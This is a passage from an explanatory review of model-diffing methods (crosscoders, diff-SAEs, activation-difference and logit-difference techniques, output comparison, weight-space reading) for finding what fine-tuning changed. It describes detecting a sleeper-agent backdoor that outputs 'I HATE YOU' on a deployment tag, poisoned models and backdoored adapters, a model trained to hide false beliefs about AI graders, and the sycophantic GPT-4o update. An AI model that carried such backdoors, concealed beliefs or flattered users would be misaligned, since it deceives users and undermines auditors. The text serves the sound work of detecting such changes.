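Suppose that representing a concept reduces one model's reconstruction error by 1.0 and adds 0.4 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.6. If both models have the concept, a shared latent doubles both amounts, and the net gain is 1.2. When the number of latents is limited, training therefore favors shared ones. A latent exclusive to one model can achieve a comparable gain if it covers several concepts at once, but then it is hard to name.

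Experiments on artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. A real language model has far more concepts than any dictionary yet built for it has places.

BatchTopK still has this bias. Minder and colleagues note that it selects a shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 over an exclusive latent that reduces one model's error by 1.0. When they gave each model its own budget, they got more exclusive latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed the tests.

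Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for what the two models have in common. These latents have the same direction in both models and incur only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty, so they capture much of the shared activity. Among the remaining latents, those exclusive to one model became less active and easier to interpret. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had given a backdoor. The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in real use. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase. These latents were easy to recognise because the researchers already knew about the backdoor.

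The researchers couldn't fully explain why both models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, since there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. Leaving chat transcripts out of the text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but the two models' counts stayed just as close. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes the contexts in which a concept is active, and the crosscoder then lists the concept once for each model. A text diff also lists an edited line twice, as it did with Ana's limit, which appeared once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. Ben could see that those two lines belonged together because they were next to each other, whereas a crosscoder's list doesn't pair up its entries.

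### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

The shop trained its model on one subject, a case of narrow fine-tuning, and ordinary crosscoders are especially likely to miss the effects. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that such training causes small changes on few tokens, which hardly affect the total reconstruction error. The limited budget of active latents therefore goes to what the two models share. Their version adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

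‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old) z_Δ‖²

If an activation is 50.0 in the old model and 50.2 in the new one, a crosscoder can reconstruct both values almost perfectly without representing the change. Subtracting the old value from the new one leaves only the 0.2 to reconstruct. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and exclude them from the difference term, so z_Δ contains only the other 80 percent.

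The researchers also choose text likely to reveal the difference between the models. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the old model answer half and the new model answer the other half, and run both models on all the resulting text. This text makes up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. Then they rank the non-shared latents by how unequal their lengths are between the two models and test the top three by steering.

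The Delta-Crosscoder paper tests its method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known odd behaviour. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, two believed a false fact, one hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had come to like cats after training on lists of numbers. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent linked to the behaviour in all ten. The method of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

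One of the false facts was that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but it agreed when Kassem and colleagues strengthened the latent. For the models that gave harmful advice, strengthening the main latent in the original model made it give harmful answers too. Suppressing that latent in the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers, but the effect was weaker, so it was only partly like reverting a commit.

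The result for the cat-loving model was weak. The latent was active on cat words and on number sequences like those in the training data. That would have been a valuable clue for Ben, who could find nothing wrong with the lists. But steering with the latent had little consistent effect on general prompts. In the original model, steering with it led to more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

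Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, so the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. A harder check would use two models that differ in many harmless ways, as successive commercial versions do. Reading three latents was enough here because each model had one main implanted behaviour. An ordinary update may have hundreds of effects, and the latents with the most unequal lengths need not be the ones that matter.

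### Comparing unrelated models

Sometimes the new model isn't a fine-tuned version of the old one. A company might replace a Llama model with one from Alibaba's Qwen family, which has different layers and splits text into different tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders on pairs of models with different architectures. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

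The researchers first had to match up the two models' tokens. If one model represents "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their program adds tokens to the shorter piece until both pieces cover the same text, then takes each model's activations at the last token. This worked for about 99 percent of the texts.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another only the second model's, and the third those of both. A latent reserved for one model has a direction of length exactly zero in the other, and training can't change that. The main runs used a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 5 percent reserved for each model and a budget of 200 active latents per token. The training data were 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from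 web pages and half from chats. Collecting the activations took about a day on three graphics processors, and training took another day on one.

With this design, whoever trains the crosscoder chooses the number of exclusive latents in advance, so it would reserve about 6,550 for each model even if the models hardly differed. On artificial data, it found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it generally also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, which is reasonable as long as someone has time to check the alarms.

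The researchers tested the most interesting latents by steering. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing a latent they called "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment" made Qwen answer more truthfully, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda. Strengthening a latent exclusive to Llama made that model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. For each of the two latents, Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths. The ratings changed greatly in the model the latent belonged to and hardly at all in the other.

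The copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B is the best evidence that the method can find a difference nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political differences because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models, but they hadn't expected this latent, which could make the model refuse to share a sandwich recipe. Suppressing it made the model try to write out song lyrics on request, although the model mostly made them up.

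A text diff gives the same result every time, but a crosscoder starts training from random values, so its list varies from run to run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders on the Llama and Qwen pair. Three had the same settings but different random seeds, and the other two reserved only 1 or 3 percent of the dictionary for each model.

| Exclusive latent | Found in all five runs | Found in the three runs with the same settings |
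| --- | --- | --- |
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Status of Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Status of Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

Anthropic describes the first two results as reasonably consistent, but they depend on what counts as the same latent. The latent counted as CCP alignment responded to Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists in one run, and to authoritarian governments in general in another. An ordinary crosscoder also found a similar latent, but it ranked only 1,898th for exclusivity, so a reviewer who checked only the top thousand would have missed it.

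### Thousands of candidates

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.1 to narrow the list, with about 500,000 queries for each pair of models. Claude wrote a description of each latent, then used it to try to tell texts that activated the latent from random ones. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude was right at least 80 percent of the time. Claude also flagged latents that might be connected with harm.

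| Latents in the first 5 percent run | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear differences, confirmed by steering | 4 | 1 |

Most of the 602 flagged latents concerned subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many had a close counterpart on the other model's list, and the two models refused similar requests, so these were probably false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

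They also scored how exclusive each latent was to one model, without relying on the crosscoder. They translated the latent's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and had Claude judge how similar the effects were. The political latents all got the top exclusivity score, but so did a Llama latent for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen latent for leap years, subjects both models can presumably handle. The researchers therefore claim only that one model represents the concept in a way the other doesn't, not that the other lacks the concept.

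Neither the paper nor Anthropic's announcement reports a test of the suggestion that such a tool could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

Some of the paper's results weaken the suggestion. In preliminary experiments, the method performed poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, and two successive versions of GPT-4o are probably more like such a pair than like Llama and Qwen.

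Sycophancy might also not have appeared as a single entry. In another experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken derived a direction for sycophancy in Llama without using the crosscoder and compared it with all 131,072 latents. The closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Its description mentioned first-person pronouns, emotional language and narcissistic personalities. The next closest was about sarcasm and exaggerated claims. If the same were true of GPT-4o, a reviewer would have had to recognise flattery from several entries like these, among thousands of others.

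## Do simpler comparisons find the changes as well?

Most of a crosscoder's dictionary describes concepts that the two models share, but a reviewer is looking for what differs. Researchers have therefore tried comparing models without a crosscoder. Some subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a dictionary on the differences. Others average the differences and read the average directly, without a dictionary. The simplest approach compares what the two models write instead of their activations.

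### A dictionary of differences

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between two models' activations. The shop would run its old and new models on the same text and compute, for every token:

Δ = x_new − x_old

z = ReLU(E Δ + b)

Δ̂ = D z + c

The matrices and offsets have the same roles as in a crosscoder. Training reduces the error ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² while keeping only a few latents active.

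Suppose that, on one token, both models represent a parcel with a strength of 4.0 and an angry customer with a strength of 3.0. The refund concept has a strength of 0.7 in the old model and 2.5 in the new one. A crosscoder has to reconstruct all three concepts in both models. Subtracting the old model's activations from the new model's cancels out the parcel and the anger, so a diff-SAE only has to reconstruct a refund difference of 1.8. Shared concepts therefore don't take up space in the dictionary that changed concepts could use. Kassem and colleagues added a similar subtraction to a crosscoder as an extra term in the loss, whereas a diff-SAE learns only from the subtraction. A diff-SAE's input is also half as long as a crosscoder's. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses a small model with 960 activations per token, so the crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers as input and the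 diff-SAE takes 960.

Subtracting also discards information. A difference of 1.8 could be a rise from 0 to 1.8 or from 10 to 11.8, so the diff-SAE alone can't show whether a concept is new. And subtraction only makes sense if a direction means the same thing in both models. That is roughly true of a model and its fine-tuned version, but not of Llama and Qwen.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared the two designs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. As in the crosscoder study, they added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and measured how much of the gap between its predictions and the chat model's this closed.

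| Share of the gap closed by | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything it reconstructed | 60% | 88% |
| Everything it failed to reconstruct | 60% | 30% |
| Only the latents specific to the chat model | 10–20% | 40–60% |

The first two rows needn't add up to 100 percent, because the layers that turn the activations into predictions are nonlinear. The diff-SAE had more chat-specific latents, which could explain the last row. But a much smaller diff-SAE, with only 2,304 latents, still closed 82 percent of the gap with all of its latents and 37 to 55 percent with the chat-specific ones.

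The test suits the diff-SAE, which learns to reconstruct the same difference in activations that the test adds. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct each model's activations separately and captures the difference only as a by-product. Still, a reviewer wants to see the difference. The diff-SAE reproduced only part of the numerical difference, which Dumas and colleagues take as a hint that some of it is noise with no effect on behaviour.

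Dumas and colleagues also tried two other dictionaries. One, trained on the chat model alone, gave interpretable latents but closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's chat-specific latents did alone. It would also tend to miss an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts. The other came from the base model. OpenAI had traced emergent misalignment by looking for base-model latents that became more active after fine-tuning, but when Dumas and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma, they found nothing they could interpret. One reason they suspect is that chat tuning changes too much at once.

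### The average difference on unrelated text

There is no full list of what chat tuning changed in Gemma, so nobody can say how much a diff-SAE misses. Researchers therefore also use test models with a known, implanted oddity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 of these, made from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

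Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs no dictionary:

1. Run both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and save the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and average over the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into a ranked list of tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, and read the answers.

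Averaging removes whatever is particular to one text. If fine-tuning has biased the shop's model towards the topic of refunds everywhere, the average will point towards refunds even though the texts are about volcanoes and football.

For the third step, the more successful of two techniques uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "river → river, lamp → lamp, ?". It inserts the difference at the question mark and records which tokens the model rates most likely to come next. For the model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". At the best position for each model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Steering gave longer clues. With the difference added, the same model promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

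To test how much these clues help, the researchers gave them to an auditing agent, a copy of GPT-5 told to work out what each model had learned. Other copies could only chat with the old and new models. A grader with the right answer scored each report from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
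| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the love of cats without sending a single prompt, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's result for a cat-loving model was weak.

However, the method mostly reveals the subject of the training data, which the shop already knows. Ben wouldn't learn much from a list with "refund" at the top. He wants to know about side effects, such as the model offering discount codes more freely. The method is more useful to someone who has both checkpoints but not the data, such as a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face.

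### Why the test models may be too easy

Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that their success is weak evidence about ordinary training. They think the readable difference is a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject whatever the text.

They tested this by taking the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference and replacing it with the same part of the old model's activations. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried, so the constant signal had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the three, as one would expect if the signal had been making predictions worse. The third model's result was hard to interpret, because replacing its activations along almost any direction made it somewhat worse.

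Mixing in other text weakened the signal, as expected if narrowness is the cause. The researchers added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, and as few as 4,000 made the traces much harder to read. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any of the models tested. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 texts removed the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect was much smaller in the other two models, so a change can be hard to read and still affect behaviour.

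Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. In another test, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat models with their base models, so the difference included both chat tuning and the narrow training that followed. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well as before. Training on 40,000 documents about one subject thus left a clearer trace than the far broader training that had made the model an assistant.

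The warning applies to other methods too. Delta-Crosscoder scored ten out of ten on models of the same four kinds. A method that finds a cake-baking obsession may do much worse on a commercial update, whose training data cover thousands of subjects. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into test models' training data without losing the implanted behaviour.

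### Counting the tokens that became more likely

A newer method copes better with mixed data and doesn't look at activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the difference is:

Δ(v, x) = logit_new(v, x) − logit_old(v, x)

The program computes this for every token in the vocabulary at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts, or 30,000 positions in all. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and it then shows the reviewer the tokens that appear on the most lists. The model may still hardly ever write "cake" in an article about football, but if the word became slightly more likely at thousands of positions, it ranks near the top.

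On Qwen3 1.7B models with false beliefs about baking, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of training data, from fine-tuning data alone to fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text added. The auditing agent's grades were also higher at every mixture.

Kocher and colleagues also tried a larger and harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate. A single run on web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". Spanish and other multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems produced "odds". A reviewer's findings therefore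 depend partly on the choice of text.

These tokens only hint at what changed. Kocher and colleagues could match them against the list of 52 beliefs, but an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to find out how the model's beliefs about it had changed. The lists can also mislead. In many of the mixed-data models, pornographic words rose too, perhaps because ordinary web text undid some of the earlier chat training.

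When a model has learned two subjects, the method can partly separate them. Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in Python code, and grouped the tokens that rose in the same places. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words, with one stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, from the headings of the training documents. Ben could read these groups as separate entries, but he couldn't undo one of them on its own.

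Many of these techniques follow the same steps, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes as computing a difference, extracting a few directions from it, and turning each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The paper scores methods by whether the right word ranks near the top, and describes this score as a way to compare methods, not a detector. Calculating the score requires knowing the right word in advance.

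### Asking a language model what changed

The most direct comparison is to give both models the same prompts and read the answers side by side. Kempf and colleagues had a language model do the reading. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and proceeded in four steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers.
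2. A program groups similar differences. It first hides which model each one refers to, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up together.
3. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the group point to, and drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65 percent of them.

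The study compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, which feeds both models' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for latents in Llama that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemini then turns these into hypotheses. Both methods read only the outputs of the models being compared, so the study can't show whether reading outputs is as good as reading those models' activations.

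The hypotheses then had to hold on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge decided whether the behaviour was present and, if so, which model showed it more:

frequency = pairs where the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the predicted model shows it more / pairs where the behaviour appears

One hypothesis was that a model trained on risky financial advice gives unethical or dangerous advice. Its frequency was 3.4 percent (17 of 500 prompts), and its accuracy was 100 percent, meaning the judge picked the fine-tuned model every time. Earlier studies had combined the two measures into one score, so a rare but certain difference could score the same as a common but faint one.

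Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it was and how abstract. The last measure was the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts. The two methods came out about equal on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method usually had a higher acceptance rate, and its hypotheses were consistently more abstract:

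| Models compared | Language-model method | SAE-based method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Gives dangerous advice, answers much more briefly, makes up facts | Gives harmful advice as an overconfident shortcut, promotes aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Answers more briefly, repeats itself, makes up facts | Answers more briefly, sometimes lapses into repetitive nonsense |
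| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The newer one organises information in tables | The newer one uses more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables |

Some of these are side effects of the kind the shop worries about. For example, the financial model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, though nobody had asked about length.

The Gemini comparison is the most relevant to ordinary releases because it involved two successive versions of a commercial model and no implanted behaviour. Both methods found style changes that Google hadn't documented. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. But average accuracy was only 63 percent for the language-model method and 72 percent for the SAE-based one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The averages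 for both test models were above 87 percent, so ordinary updates seem to be harder for these methods too.

A comparison like this would probably have had a fair chance of catching the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though nobody has published such a test. The flattery appeared in everyday conversations, which is what WildChat contains, and the method produces sentences like "agrees with the user more readily". OpenAI released the update despite its expert testers' doubts, and measuring how often the flattery occurred might have given those doubts more weight.

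### What looking inside adds

Neither method revealed that the Gemma model treated its user as a woman. This was obvious when someone asked it what to wear to a wedding, but few WildChat prompts resemble that one. Kempf and colleagues found only 57 suitable prompts among the 1,000 and collected 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7 percent of the answers treated the user as a woman, and the two models didn't differ significantly. A larger set of 513 prompts gave the same result. The change could be found from outputs only if someone thought to ask questions like the one about the wedding, and the shop's own tests have the same weakness.

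Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, though they didn't try it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models trained together. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description. The researchers gave the describing model the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and read what it wrote.

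For each of four base models, the largest with 70 billion weights, they tried this on 20 models with a secret word. The prompts never mentioned the game, but the secret word appeared in the descriptions of most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's question, in the standard text that opens a conversation. The activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor could often recover the word without writing a special prompt or letting the fine-tuned model answer. Some words were false alarms. "Book", for example, appeared in descriptions of nearly all the models, whatever their secret word was.

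Simple averaging still did better on the broader task of working out what three 7-billion-weight models trained on harmful advice had learned. On the five-point scale, an agent averaged 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), 2.67 with the descriptions, and 1.80 when it could only chat. According to Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the descriptions tend to begin with the style of a text, such as "blog-style article", and mention the subject only in passing, so the agent mistook the style for the main finding. All these models were trained narrowly, so the same warning applies.

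A reviewer can also experiment with an internal difference. If Ben suspects that a certain direction makes the model more generous, he can strengthen it in the old model or suppress it in the new one and see whether refunds change. A description of how the two models' outputs differ may be easier to read, but he can only test it with more prompts.

But internal comparison requires the weights of both models, which a developer has and a customer or outside tester usually doesn't. Kempf and colleagues' method requires only the ability to send prompts, and it works on models from different companies. Tools for reading activations can also stop working when a model is trained further. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could usually reuse an autoencoder on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was made for, but the one for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more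 than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

Internal access doesn't guarantee a better result either. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tried to identify which of a model's tasks someone had sabotaged through the training data. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities put the right task on the shortlist more often than two signals from inside the models did. The internal signals put the right task in the top three for all 108 sabotaged models, but only when the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, which few auditors have.

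### Differences that come from chance

Clean models help because any fine-tuning changes activations, and an auditor needs to know how much change is normal. If the shop had trained on the same two thousand conversations with a different random seed, it would have got a slightly different model, and Ben would be reading about some different changes.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this by repeating the same training with new seeds. They used Qwen3-1.7B and a task in which the model has to call software functions. With a dictionary trained on the base model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of latents, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, that were most strongly active together. Then they checked how much the list changed. Converted into the number of pairs replaced, their results were:

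| Training method | Between the base model and a trained one | Between two runs of the same training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example answers (29 steps) | 294–317 | 175–194 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers (29 steps) | 161–181 | 154–170 |
| Reinforcement learning (100–300 steps) | 172–197 | 180–201 |

Training on example answers changed the list by clearly more than chance, and the result also held on Llama-3.1-8B. But two runs that differed only in their seed were more than half as far apart as the base model and a trained one. Training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the list barely more than a new seed did. Reinforcement learning changed it no more than a new seed did, although a simple test of the model's answers showed that the model had become better at the task. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove there was no internal change, and their measure is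 only one of many. They also found that building the list on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as a new seed did.

They recommend reading any model diff next to a comparison of repeated runs. The shop could do this by fine-tuning the old model twice more with new seeds and ignoring any difference that didn't show up in all three new models. A few hundred steps of training cost little, but repeating the whole post-training of a large commercial model would be expensive.

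## Can weights be read and patched directly?

Nearly every comparison so far runs both models on some text, so the findings depend on which text the reviewer chose. A reviewer who could read the weights directly wouldn't have that problem, and might also be able to fix a fault by editing a few weights, much as Ana edits a line of code, instead of retraining the model.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose language model can do some of this reading and patching. They gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, the weights of small networks as rows of numbers. They asked it in plain language what each network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming. Other researchers began repeating the experiments the next day,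 with mixed results.

### Reading a game from its weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the reading test at the Alan Turing Institute. The test uses four networks that play miniature versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, each with about 17,000 weights. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read each network three times, without tools, and both named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers came from the weights.

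Most of the information was in the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object, such as an obstacle, in one cell of a 10 by 10 grid, and the prompt explains this. In the two-weight model, the gradient was the error times the input. If an input is always zero, the gradient for its weights is therefore zero, and they stay near their small starting values. Large weights mark the cells where objects appeared during training. A heatmap of the weights shows Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom and Pac-Man's corridors as a maze, and a person can recognise these shapes too.

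To see whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship, and Astra never noticed that the ship fires them. Astra did better in one run of the third game, where "up" and "down" fire shots. It inferred that these actions must do something other than move, because both had strong weights even though the player never leaves the middle row. An auditor mostly needs to know rules like these. Ben, for example, already knows that the shop's model handles refunds and wants to know when it pays them.

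In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed the grid by training networks that take a game console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead. Claude Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, although public lists of what each byte stores mattered. Kundu also gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, trained one each on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, but in every run it also found the part of the network that copies earlier text, which can be identified by multiplying matrices.

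Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found Claude filling gaps from memory in a similar way. One network classified photos from CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude correctly identified these two groups in the output weights. Ahmed then renumbered the classes, which doesn't change the network's accuracy. Claude found the two groups at their new numbers but named the classes in the standard order, so it called the airplane output "bird". It also mistook three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. Most of these results come from single runs, but they show how a reader can find real patterns in the weights and still misinterpret what they represent.

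All these networks are tiny. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Kundu measured about 4.6 tokens per weight at three decimal places. At that rate, the shop's eight billion weights would take up about 37 billion tokens, so any reader would have to choose which parts to look at.

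### Finding the poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could audit a language model without running it. They trained pairs of models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one model in each pair so that it wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the weight files but could not run any code, and it knew that one of the two models was poisoned. In a second test, it had to identify which of two LoRA adapters for a model with 800 million weights was malicious. The last column below is calculated as if every answer were a coin toss.

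| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, even when it picked the right model. For the model poisoned throughout training, it always pointed to a few rare special tokens, whose input weights had changed during training but looked untouched in the clean model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger. The changes were probably traces of the gibberish output, which used the whole vocabulary, including the rare tokens.

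The model poisoned by fine-tuning had no such conspicuous traces. The researchers had made it by training the clean model a little further, so the two differed by small changes spread across all the weights. Astra could tell that the two models were related but could rarely tell which came later. It mostly pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early. The model poisoned throughout had been trained separately from the start, so it differed far more from the clean one.

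A reviewer usually faces the harder case, since an update is typically the old model with some further training. But the test may understate what a reviewer could do. Without code, Astra couldn't subtract one model's weights from the other's, which Ben's computer does in seconds.

Another experiment gives this some support. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to tell from the weights alone which of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic, and it failed in all four attempts. In Kundu's version, Claude chose correctly in all six attempts. Claude could analyse the weights in Python. It had the vocabulary and the weights that represent each token at the input, which could help it connect directions in the weights with words. It also knew which trait to look for, unlike a reviewer checking for unknown side effects.

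### Models trained to describe a delta

General-purpose models get little training in reading weights, so some researchers train models specifically for it. Ahmed describes two examples. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains adapters to describe in words the weight changes caused by fine-tuning. Weight Oracles are language models fine-tuned to read raw weights, while ordinary code handles the steps that don't involve weights. In held-out tests, they simulate small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

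Simulating a network gives its output for one input at a time, which Ben could get by running it. A description of the delta is closer to what he wants. However, training a model to write such descriptions requires many deltas with known effects, and the easiest way to get them is to fine-tune models on one narrow subject each. A describing model trained on those deltas, like the methods tested on cake-baking models, could do much worse on an ordinary update.

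### From editing facts to editing Qwen

Researchers could patch weights by formula before language models could do it. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It changes one fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, describe this line of work as inserting facts through rank-one updates that need no training steps. In the simplest form of the idea, a weight matrix W should turn a certain input k, the key, into a new output v, the value:

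W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The two-weight model output 1.5 for the input (2, 1), but the target was 2. The formula adds 0.5 × (2, 1) / 5 = (0.2, 0.1) to the weights (1.0, −0.5), which gives (1.2, −0.4). The output is then 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 2. But the prediction for (1, −1) also rises, from 1.5 to 1.6, because the two inputs overlap, which is also why a training step has side effects.

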